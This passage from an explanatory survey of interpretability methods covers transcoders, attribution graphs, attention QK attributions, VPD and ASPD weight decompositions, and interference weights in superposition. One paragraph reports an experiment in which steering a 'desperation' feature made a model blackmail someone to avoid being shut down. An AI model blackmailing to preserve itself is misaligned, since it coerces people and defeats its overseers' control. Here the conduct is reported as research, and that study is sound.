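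TWERA is worst at detecting inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, and the formula gives the link a value of zero. Attribution graphs can also miss inhibition, since by default they show only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that represent being unable to answer. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan would omit the suppressed features, although their inactivity is part of the reason the model answers.

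### Ten groups of similar features

Anthropic's researchers tested whether downstream links help beyond the green example by assembling ten groups of three to five features. The features in a group looked alike by the usual descriptions, but only one of them changed the model's answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to have this effect.

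In one case, the prompt was "What is the color of a sapphire?", and three features seemed to be about blue. The first feature's downstream links led to the red, green and blue channels that screens use, and the second's were not specific to blue. The third's were consistently about naming the colour blue, and it was the only one of the three that changed the answer when inhibited, from "blue" to "red".

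The score is the normalised rank of the right feature, $(\text{rank} - 1)/(\text{number of candidates} - 1)$. It is 0 if the right feature always comes first, 1 if it always comes last, and 0.5 on average for random guessing. The last column of the table gives the score as an average place among four candidates.

| What the model saw about each feature | Normalised rank | Place among four |
|---|---|---|
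| Texts that activate it | 0.457 | 2.37 |
| The same, with the words it promotes | 0.446 | 2.34 |
| Activating texts, with downstream features | 0.381 | 2.14 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.07 |
| (Random guessing) | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The ranking was hardly better than chance with activating texts alone. Adding downstream features helped more than adding the promoted words, but even with all three, the right feature ranked only slightly above the middle on average.

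Ten groups is also a very small sample. The researchers repeated each ranking with the features in different orders, which reduces the effect of order but adds no new groups. Moving the right feature from last place to first in a single group would have changed the average by about 0.1, more than the 0.076 gained by adding downstream features to the activating texts. The researchers also chose features that were hard to tell apart using the usual descriptions, so the results are weak evidence of how often those descriptions fail in general.

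The researchers tested the model in a scenario where it could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. They strengthened several "desperation" features one at a time, and only the one linked to acting on desperation, rather than discussing it, made the model commit blackmail.

Some of the remaining error may come from redundancy, as with GPT-2 small's backup name movers. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that most cross-layer features had no effect when removed one at a time. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in Gemma 2 2B, and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B. A feature can therefore have the expected links and still not change the answer when a researcher inhibits it.

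### WeightLens and CircuitLens

Golimblevskaia and colleagues use connections to write the descriptions themselves. Their first method, WeightLens, needs neither a large collection of text nor a language model to explain what it finds. It works through a model's transcoders from the first layer to the last:

1. It multiplies a feature's encoder vector by the vectors of all tokens and keeps any token whose score is far above the rest. It can also use the decoder vector to find words that the feature promotes.
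2. It looks for earlier features with unusually large virtual weights to this one and adds the tokens in their descriptions to the list.
3. It runs each candidate token through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature.

The last step guards against large weights that have no effect in practice. It also limits the method to features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. WeightLens produced a description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B.

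In Gemma 2 2B, texts written to fit WeightLens descriptions activated the features at least as well as texts written to fit descriptions based on activating examples. But the features also responded more often to things the WeightLens descriptions left out, probably because many features depend partly on context. When WeightLens found no description for a feature, the usual method of describing it from activating examples tended to do badly too.

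CircuitLens explains features that depend on context. For each text that activates a feature, it traces which earlier tokens contributed through attention heads and hides the others. It then groups the texts by the heads and earlier features that contributed, has a language model describe each group, and combines the descriptions. It can also trace which words in the model's subsequent output the feature influenced.

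One feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B was active on various people and things with no obvious pattern. The contributing tokens showed that each was something the text had already mentioned or had marked with a word such as "the", "this" or "former". Another feature, in layer 21, was active on "on" and certain verbs, but it mainly made the model write phrases such as "the basis of" or "based on".

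With a collection of 24 million tokens, CircuitLens produced descriptions that were competitive with, and sometimes better than, ordinary ones based on much larger collections. It did best with 2.3 billion tokens, so it still depends on the data. Neither method nor the ordinary descriptions did well at predicting how changing a feature's activity would affect the model's output. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy and suggest testing groups of features together. Until someone does that, there is better evidence that these descriptions capture what activates a feature than that they capture its effect on the output.

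### Circuits the model may not use

A transcoder can give the same outputs as an MLP but compute them differently. If it does, the links between its features describe the transcoder's computation, not the model's.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this can happen in a network that replaces each number in its input with its absolute value:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

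Each number has two neurons of its own and has no effect on the others. When the inputs were random, a transcoder trained on the network recovered almost exactly these neurons. But when 5% of the training inputs were the same list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, the transcoder also learned a feature just for that list. The features for the first three numbers shifted so that they were inactive on it. This lowers the sparsity penalty, which is smaller for one active feature than for three.

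The output is still right on the repeated list, but it goes wrong when the input changes slightly. Suppose the special feature adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result to all three places. For (1, 1, 1) it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). For (0.8, 1, 1) it gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), whereas the network gives (0.8, 1, 1). An attribution graph would show the three numbers influencing one another, which they never do in the network.

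Because of this difference, Olah proposes penalising a transcoder during training when its Jacobian differs from the MLP's. The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy network, the penalty removed the special feature. But an exact match may be the wrong aim for a language model. If the MLP stores features in superposition, its Jacobian also contains side effects of the overlap, which a good explanation should leave out.

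An ordinary transcoder can also go only so far wrong, because it replaces a single layer and has to produce the right output there. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network takes four true-or-false inputs and checks whether exactly one of the first two and exactly one of the last two are true. The first layer checks each pair, and the second combines the results.

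The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features detected whole combinations of the four inputs and wrote the final answer directly, like a lookup table. The resulting circuit has only one step, although the network uses two. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered both steps.

The researchers argue that the training objective encourages such shortcuts. Each additional active feature adds to the sparsity penalty, but a feature that is already active can write to more layers while increasing the penalty only slightly. In the version Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's decoder vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length 2. If four separate features each write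 one of those vectors, their lengths add up to 4.

A shortcut that always gives the right answer can still mislead, because people use circuits to predict the effects of interventions as well as outputs. The transcoder was right on all 16 of the small network's possible inputs. But removing the neuron in the network's second layer breaks the network, and a circuit with no features in that layer doesn't show this.

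The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The two tools also gave different accounts of how Gemma 2 2B recites a well-known software licence, in which "sell" follows a list of other verbs. With separate transcoders, general features for lists of present-tense verbs helped to produce "sell". Inhibiting them made the model write "selling", and they had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The cross-layer circuit contained no such features and looked like pure memorisation. Nobody knows the true circuit, but the result on the made-up licence suggests the cross-layer account leaves something out.

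Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged this risk when they introduced the method. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not show this. They treat a graph as a source of hypotheses to test on the original model, as the hex prompt did for the green features. Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one. When they changed an activation in both the model and its corrected substitute, the effects one layer later were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew with every further layer, so short links in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

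According to Neuronpedia, other groups have built their own versions of attribution graphs and reproduced many of the original findings. These findings are therefore unlikely to result from programming errors, but tools trained with the same objective may share the same bias.

Newer training methods reduce the errors without clearly removing the bias. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B with a fixed total of 360 active features per token, which it could spread freely over 36 layers. In the middle of the model, layers that were harder to reproduce generally got more features, as they should. But layer 3 got 13.8 on average although it was easy to reproduce, and the last layer got 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues connect the large share for early layers with features there being able to write to many layers while using little of the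 total. Their circuits were more complete than earlier ones, meaning more of the influence in the graph passed through features instead of error terms, but a lookup table with no errors would also score well on that measure.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) question separate transcoders as well. In 13 public transcoders, a large share of the active features in late layers, often about half, were close copies of single MLP neurons. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The neuron copies alone scored just as high, while all the other features together scored only about 0.05. The other features were also less likely than the copies to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

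In two cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote most to later layers tended to be the least similar to any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the links across layers are not faithful to the model. The low Jacobian match is a warning sign but not proof, because the Jacobian only describes small changes, and superposition can blur it, as Olah describes. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found cases where transcoders did better than neurons. Transcoder features picked out specific two-word phrases that no single neuron represented cleanly, and they separated "red" from the other meanings of three neurons.

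A direct test requires a language model whose true units are known. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built one by training a small model on children's stories and allowing only eight neurons per MLP layer to be active at a time. Most of these neurons were easy to interpret. The researchers then trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer and compared the vectors they learned with those of the neurons. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and its closest match was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder came closer to the true units but did not recover them exactly, even though the researchers had given it the right number of features and of active features. Nobody knows these numbers for an ordinary model.

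## Attention computed by several heads at once

An attribution graph takes attention patterns as given, so it can show that information moved from the word "banana" to a later token, but not why a head attended to "banana". On many prompts, why a head attended to a particular token is the main thing to explain. For example, a model has to attend to the right option to answer a multiple-choice question, and the graph doesn't explain why it attends to that option.

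In most of the circuits in earlier sections, each attention head also counts as one module, although the transformer architecture doesn't require this. The heads in a layer all read the same stream and add their outputs together, so a computation can be spread across several heads, and a single head can contribute to more than one computation.

### Splitting an attention score

A head's attention score, $x_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s$, depends on the stream at the current position (the query side) and at an earlier one (the key side). Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use sparse autoencoders to write each of the two vectors as a sum of features. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$, strength $a_i$ on the query side and strength $b_i$ on the key side, then

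$$x_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \big(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\big)$$

plus terms for a constant bias and for whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Each term belongs to one pair of features, one on each side. The researchers call these terms QK attributions, and sorting them by size shows which pairs raised or lowered the score.

They also need to know which heads carried a given link. The number of possible routes through heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. They therefore train an autoencoder on the stream at every layer and draw links only between neighbouring layers, where each route passes through at most one head. The drawback is that links through MLPs, which transcoders make linear, are now nonlinear and may hold only for the prompt at hand.

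In one case study, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "yellow" was changed to "red". The researchers expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "No" led to one for discordant statements. Both features got strong input from the "banana" token, mostly from features for bananas and for nouns in general. These input features differed slightly between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers. But one group of heads, which the researchers named concordance heads, carried the link in the yellow prompt, and a different group, the discordance heads, carried it in the red prompt.

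The QK attributions show what selected the heads. "Yellow" on the query side paired with "banana" on the key side raised the concordance heads' score and lowered the discordance heads' score, while "red" paired with "banana" did the reverse. In an invented example, suppose "yellow" has a strength of 2 and "banana" a strength of 3. If the fixed term $d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j$ is 0.5 in a concordance head and −0.5 in a discordance head, the pair adds 3 to the first head's score and subtracts 3 from the second's.

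To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the yellow prompt, but only in the query input to these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of one of these heads could also change the answer, and scaling several had a stronger effect. The same heads seemed to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", so they may check more than colours, though the researchers don't know how much more.

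Because positions compete in the softmax, explaining why a head attended to one token may also require explaining why it ignored the others. The researchers had no automatic way to identify the important inhibitory terms. Autoencoder error terms can also hide part of the computation. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the researchers could explain why heads attended to the correct option but not how the model had identified it as correct.

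*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances (2026)* cites Jain and Wallace (2019) as a reason for caution about attention patterns. They found a low correlation between how much attention parts of the input receive and how important those parts are for the output. QK attributions explain where a head attends, but a separate measurement is needed to show that the attention affected the output.

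### Features that need more than one head

Kamath and colleagues often had to intervene on many heads together. In an experiment on the repeated name "Aunt Sally", they changed roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many, so self-repair was part of the reason. The number they still needed suggests that many heads were doing similar work.

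Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested more directly whether features belong to single heads in *Progress on Attention*. They trained a kind of transcoder for attention layers in which each feature moves between positions according to its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns, and compared it with a version in which each feature had to use a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features were harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

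A feature that can use any mixture of heads is more flexible than one tied to a single head, so some of this advantage would probably appear even if the model kept its heads separate. The worse interpretability is harder to explain by this flexibility. Jermyn and colleagues treated the result as moderate evidence that attention features are in superposition across heads. They also found signs of sharing across layers, since an autoencoder trained on the heads of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate ones.

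These transcoders use the original model's attention patterns, so they can't explain how the patterns form. Jermyn and colleagues considered explaining how they form the main unsolved problem.

### Decomposing the weights

Another approach ignores the boundaries between heads and splits the weights themselves. The singular value decomposition does this for one matrix, but its pieces must be orthogonal, and it can't produce more of them than the matrix has dimensions. A model that stores features in superposition may need more.

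Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced a method called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition) that removes both restrictions. Most of the core team worked at Goodfire, an interpretability company. VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each rank-one subcomponent $c$ reads along the direction $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. The matrix $\Delta$ is the original matrix minus the sum of the subcomponents, and training keeps $\Delta$ small.

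Many decompositions satisfy this equation, and VPD looks for one in which few subcomponents matter on any given input. A separate neural network estimates the causal importance $g_c$ of every subcomponent at every token, on a scale from 0 to 1. An importance of 0 means that one can remove the subcomponent at that token, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. An importance of 1 means that one can't. To test these estimates, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1:

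$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top} + m_\Delta \Delta \qquad\qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 must stay at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from zero to full. The leftover $\Delta$ always counts as unimportant. The model's output should stay nearly the same for every permitted combination of masks.

VPD's test is much stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. Suppose three subcomponents add 3, 5 and −5 to the same number. Removing the last two together leaves the total at 3, so they would count as unimportant under the simpler test. But removing only the second changes the total to −2, and removing only the third changes it to 8. VPD therefore has to count all three as important.

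The strict requirement also rules out a lookup table with a separate subcomponent for every text in the training data. Each subcomponent would produce the right output for its own text and be the only one marked as important there. The table would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly but would have nothing to do with how the model works. It fails VPD's test because the masks also switch on subcomponents invented for other texts, and these spoil the output.

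There are too many combinations of masks to try them all, so during training VPD draws some masks at random and finds others by adversarial search, which repeatedly adjusts the masks in the direction that changes the output most. Its predecessor, SPD (stochastic parameter decomposition), used only random masks. SPD had replaced APD (attribution-based parameter decomposition), whose components were each as large as the whole model, so they took too much memory.

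Two further penalties keep the description short. One penalises importance, so that few subcomponents matter at each token. The other penalises subcomponents that matter too often, because a single rank-one matrix can perform two unrelated functions, for example one when the input points along $v_c$ and the other when it points the opposite way. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions.

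The researchers applied VPD to a language model with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters. They decomposed the 28 million parameters outside the token embeddings. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, only about 10,000 were ever important, and an average of 205 were in use at each token position. The number used hardly changed when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original. With transcoders, a larger dictionary led to more features in use, partly because broad features split into narrower ones.

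### One subcomponent in several heads

A layer's query matrix is a stack of six smaller matrices, one for each head. A subcomponent of the whole stack reads one direction of the stream but can write to the queries of all six heads. The same is true of keys. In head $h$, the link between query subcomponent $c$ and key subcomponent $c'$ therefore depends on the parts $u^{h}_{Q,c}$ and $u^{h}_{K,c'}$ that they write in that head:

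$$S^{h}_{c,c'}(\tau) = \big(u^{h}_{Q,c}\big)^{\top} R_\tau\, u^{h}_{K,c'}$$

The model uses rotary position embeddings, and $R_\tau$ is the rotation for two tokens $\tau$ positions apart. When the reading directions are scaled to length 1, this is the static interaction strength. The researchers also adjust its sign so that a positive value means the pair usually raises the attention score.

The data-dependent interaction strength is what the pair adds to the score on a particular text:

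$$\big(v_{Q,c} \cdot x_t\big)\; S^{h}_{c,c'}(\tau)\; \big(v_{K,c'} \cdot x_s\big)$$

The head's full attention score is the sum of these contributions over all pairs. QK attributions also sum over pairs, but here the items in each pair are pieces of the model's own weights. If a pair has a static strength of 2 in one head and 0.5 in another, and its two activations are 1.5 and 2, it adds 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6 to the first head's score and 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 1.5 to the second's. If either activation is 0, the pair adds nothing in any head.

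#### Attention to the previous token

Head 1.1 (layer 1, head 1, both counted from zero) gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so by the usual tests it is a previous-token head. Other heads in the layer also attend to the previous token, though less. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a common source, starting with the largest subcomponents, query 316 and key 329. These were also the subcomponents most often important in their matrices, on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively.

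Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 both have their largest weights in head 1.1 but also have substantial weights in other heads. In several heads, their static interaction is strong when the two tokens are close together and weak or negative when they are far apart. Ablating query 316 sharply reduced average attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating any other query subcomponent made no distinguishable difference to the average pattern. On individual prompts, removing only the 316–329 pair's contribution to the attention scores also destroyed the attention to recent tokens.

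The second test matters because query 316 belongs to more than one pair. Key 119 responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and". Together with query 316, it makes heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. Head 1.4 can attend to boundaries many tokens back, while head 1.2 attends only to very recent ones. Ablating query 316 removes the attention due to both pairs, so we can't attribute the effect to either one.

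"Previous-token head" is therefore an incomplete description of head 1.1, and it leaves out the other heads that do the same computation. Using several heads may let the model copy more information from the previous token than one head could. The researchers found that the heads mostly read from and write to different parts of the stream, but they describe this evidence as weak because the overlaps were close to those of random matrices.

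#### "It is" and "there is"

Query subcomponent 308 is strongly active on most forms of "to be" and on related verbs such as "seems", "remain" and "exists". A description based on the text that activates it would probably mention these verbs and score well, even though the subcomponent's causal importance is low on many of them. It usually matters in phrases such as "it is unusual" or "there are several", but usually not after "she", "he" or "they".

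The difference comes from the keys. A query subcomponent can affect the output only by changing where the model attends, which requires an active key subcomponent to interact with. Query 308 interacts most strongly with key 218, which responds to "it", and key 485, which responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". After "she", neither key is active unless one of these words came earlier, so query 308 adds little to the attention scores however active it is.

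Both interactions are strongest in head 1.3, weaker in head 1.5, and almost absent elsewhere, so this computation involves fewer heads than attention to the previous token does. The two keys partly duplicate each other, but in "make it probable", key 218 leads to attention on "it" and key 485 does not.

The detector is also cruder than a grammatical description suggests. It responds both to the empty "it" in "it is unusual" and to the "it" in "it is mine", which refers to something. It can also make a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The researchers found these patterns by reading examples and comparing interaction strengths. They didn't run an ablation like the one on query 316, so this account has less experimental support. They also haven't traced how later layers use the result.

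### Circuits of subcomponents

To trace computations through the whole model, Bushnaq and colleagues built attribution graphs with subcomponents as nodes. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers searched for the subcomponents needed for this prediction and found 150 using adversarial masks. They found six when they only required a small set that worked with everything else switched off.

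The six subcomponents form two paths that are easy to understand. One carries information about femaleness from "princess" to the next position through the attention heads of layer 3. The other starts from the verb "lost" and raises the probability of pronouns that could follow it. The strongest links in the large graph belong to the same two paths. When the researchers ablated the last subcomponent of the first path from the full model, the model's top prediction changed to "his". The six subcomponents alone also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

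| State of the subcomponents outside the circuit | Probability of "her", 6 kept | Probability of "her", 150 kept |
|---|---|---|
| All off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Partly on, at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Partly on, chosen by adversarial search | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small circuit does better than the full model on the first two tests, but the last row shows that it leaves out part of how the model predicts "her". The six subcomponents raise the probability of "her", while other parts of the model would predict different words, and still others normally suppress those predictions. When everything outside the circuit is switched off, the suppression isn't needed because the parts that would predict different words are off too.

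A second example shows how such a test can make a necessary part look irrelevant. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. This depends on layer 1 attention, where query 316 and keys 329 and 119 help move information about the opening bracket. Ablating the outputs of layer 1 attention at that position in the full model lowered the probability to 0.015. The researchers then removed these outputs from their circuit of 158 subcomponents. The circuit still gave ">" a probability of nearly 1 with the rest of the model switched off, but only 0.021 with adversarial masks.

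Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects many published circuits, since most search methods don't use an adversary. The objection is strong, but how much it matters depends on what a circuit is for. The six subcomponents identify two real paths to the answer in a form that people can follow, but they don't fully account for the prediction, and the researchers did not try to understand all 150. Even the larger circuit is incomplete, because adversarial masks still lowered its prediction below the model's own.

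The links in these graphs also come from gradients, so they have the same weakness as attribution patching when a head gives nearly all its attention to one token.

### Editing an emoticon

If a subcomponent's two directions describe its function, changing one of them should have a predictable effect. The researchers found six subcomponents in a layer 2 MLP matrix that are active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the writing direction of one of these subcomponents with the direction for the token "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, but mostly continued text as usual after colons elsewhere.

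The researchers compared this edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a small trained matrix to an existing one. LoRA trained on ten examples changed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but it changed the model's behaviour on other text more. LoRA trained on 947 examples was better on both measures, though the manual edit needed no training beyond the decomposition itself. The researchers say they picked this task because the model had subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so most other behaviours may be harder to isolate.

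### How much of the model VPD captures

The decomposed model works almost as well as the original when every subcomponent is switched on. Its average loss (the error in predicting the next token) is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Switching off the supposedly unimportant subcomponents raises the loss further. To put these losses in perspective, the researchers report how far into training the original model had the same loss.

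| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones partly on, at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The masked versions recover only 8 to 27% of the training compute, which sounds worse than the increases in loss. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a small increase in loss can correspond to most of the compute. An increase of 0.31, the largest in the table, means the model gives the correct token about 27% less probability on a typical prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a result of 10% of training compute for GPT-4 with a single layer replaced by a sparse autoencoder, but such percentages are hard to compare between models.

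In an initial comparison, VPD also increased the loss less than transcoders did, for the same number of active parts, when the researchers replaced all four MLPs. But VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally train on each layer's output. When the researchers gave the methods matching objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead.

The adversarial results are a more serious problem, because the case for VPD's faithfulness depends on them. The researchers ran the search for more steps than in training and used KL divergence to measure how far the output moved from the original. KL divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.

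| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At 20 steps, the model's text still made some sense. By 160, it had almost nothing to do with the original. Partially removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore ruins the model's output.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that perfect robustness would be the wrong goal. In a model with superposition, unused parts produce small stray signals that normally cancel out. If an adversarial search removes all but the signals that push in the same direction, even a correct decomposition would fail the test. This is a reasonable point, but it leaves the method without a clear standard for how much robustness is enough. The researchers have no satisfying answer, and suggest requiring robustness only for ablations someone might realistically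 want to perform. They also expect that better search methods could make the decomposition considerably more robust.

In a discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the researchers said that VPD would have trouble telling circuits apart if a layer contained many that the model used on every token of every text. This is because VPD separates computations by the different tokens on which the model needs them.

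### Larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that VPD is hard to scale partly because it learns from the model's final output, which can be many layers away from the matrix in question. Their method, ASPD (activation-supported parameter decomposition), trains each decomposition to reproduce the output of its own matrix:

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_c g_{t,c}\, u_c\, \big(v_c \cdot x_t\big)$$

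It also ties each weight component to a feature. An encoder finds a few active features in the residual stream at each token, and $g_{t,c}$ is 1 if feature $c$ is active at token $t$ and 0 otherwise. The same features must also reconstruct the stream, as in a sparse autoencoder. Each component therefore has a feature that indicates when the model uses it, as well as the directions it reads and writes.

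Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models. In an intruder test, they gave a language model four texts on which a component was active and one from another component, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. In an editing test, they deleted the components that most affected a chosen feature and measured how much of the resulting change fell on that feature, relative to deleting the same number of random components.

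| Test and method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder found, ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Intruder found, transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Intruder found, VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Editing precision, ASPD | 3.1× | 2.7× | 6.7× |
| Editing precision, transcoder | 3.0× | 4.3× | 2.5× |
| Editing precision, VPD | 0.9× | 0.5× | 0.9× |

In the two larger models, VPD's components were hardly more coherent than chance, even after the researchers ignored those with low importance. They ran VPD on single matrices, whereas its inventors decomposed a whole model together, so the comparison may not show VPD at its best. When the researchers edited Qwen-3-8B, deleting ASPD's components was 6.7 times as precise as deleting random ones, but only about 5% of the total change fell on the chosen feature.

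ASPD also drops the requirements that made VPD distinctive, which were that the components add up to the original weights and that the output survive when unneeded components are ablated (removed) in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding similar requirements to their transcoder, and most of its scores got worse. Without these requirements, ASPD has less protection against components that reproduce a matrix's output in a way the model doesn't. The researchers agree that the ablation requirement may be valuable and leave it for future work.

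They then decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and looked for the name-picking circuit. They generally rank links with a score much like ERA, but between components instead of features. For this circuit, they measured the corresponding contributions on a single prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

The main links between heads also appeared between their components. An output component of duplicate-token head 3.0 responds to repeated names, and one of induction head 5.5 responds to repeated sequences. Each was among its head's strongest inputs to two value components of S-inhibition head 8.6. These value components respond to names and pronouns, and more strongly when these are repeated. Outputs of head 8.6 feed query components of name mover 9.6 and of a negative name mover. Deleting one important query component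 and one important key component of head 8.6 sharply reduced its attention to the second "John".

These components explain some steps only in general terms. In head 5.5, a query component for names interacts with a key component for tokens that follow a name. Deleting both removed the head's attention to the token after the first "John". But the key component covers tokens that follow any name, so it can't explain why the head attends to the token after "John" in particular. The researchers found no component for "the token after John".

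Head 9.6, at the end of the circuit, also has no component specific to "Mary". Its most important component at that position responds to women in general, promoting female names and suppressing male ones. This is enough to choose between Mary and John, but not between Mary and Anna. The only prompt had one female and one male name, so the analysis can't distinguish a mechanism that avoids a repeated name from one that favours a gender.

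## Every connection in a one-layer language model

Researchers found most of the circuits so far by starting from one behaviour or one prompt. To describe a whole model, they would have to start from its weights, which are the same for every text. In their study of superposition, Elhage and colleagues suggested that trained networks may be noisily simulating much larger, sparser networks with a separate unit for each feature. If so, listing the virtual weights between all the features might recover the larger network. But many virtual weights, including some of the largest, do nothing useful.

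### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to copy three features through a space with only two dimensions. It can store them along three directions of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0) \qquad w_2 = \big(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big) \qquad w_3 = \big(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big)$$

The dot products of these directions give the virtual weights:

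$$W^{\top}W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The task needs only the 1s on the diagonal. A ReLU at the output hides the effect of the −0.5s as long as only one feature is active:

| Active features | Before the ReLU | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
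| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

When two features are active, each reduces the other's output from 1 to 0.5. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls this simultaneous interference, and calls it alternating interference when only one of the features is present. Simultaneous interference does little harm when the features are rare, as with the pentagon of five features described earlier.

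Read as a circuit diagram, these weights correctly show that the three features inhibit one another, but the task doesn't require this inhibition. The −0.5s are interference weights, which are virtual weights that exist only because features share dimensions and that are useless or harmful.

The sign of the overlap also matters. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlaps as the harmful ones, because they can make an absent feature seem present and a ReLU doesn't remove them. But in the triangle, negative overlaps are also harmful when two features occur together.

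Finding the right features doesn't solve the problem. In Anthropic's research updates of May 2023, Olah pointed out that if two layers both store features in superposition, the weights between those features must be in superposition as well. Suppose feature $i$ has direction $u_i$ in the earlier layer, feature $j$ has direction $v_j$ in the later one, and the ideal weight between them is $W^*_{ij}$. If the network stores all the ideal weights in one small matrix, the weight it ends up with between features $k$ and $l$ is

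$$\sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\,(u_i \cdot u_k)(v_j \cdot v_l)$$

This sum contains the intended weight $W^*_{kl}$ plus a contribution from every other weight whose features overlap with $k$ and $l$. If both layers use the three directions of the triangle and each feature has an ideal weight of 1 to its own copy, the sum for that connection is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. The sum for each unwanted connection between different features is −0.75.

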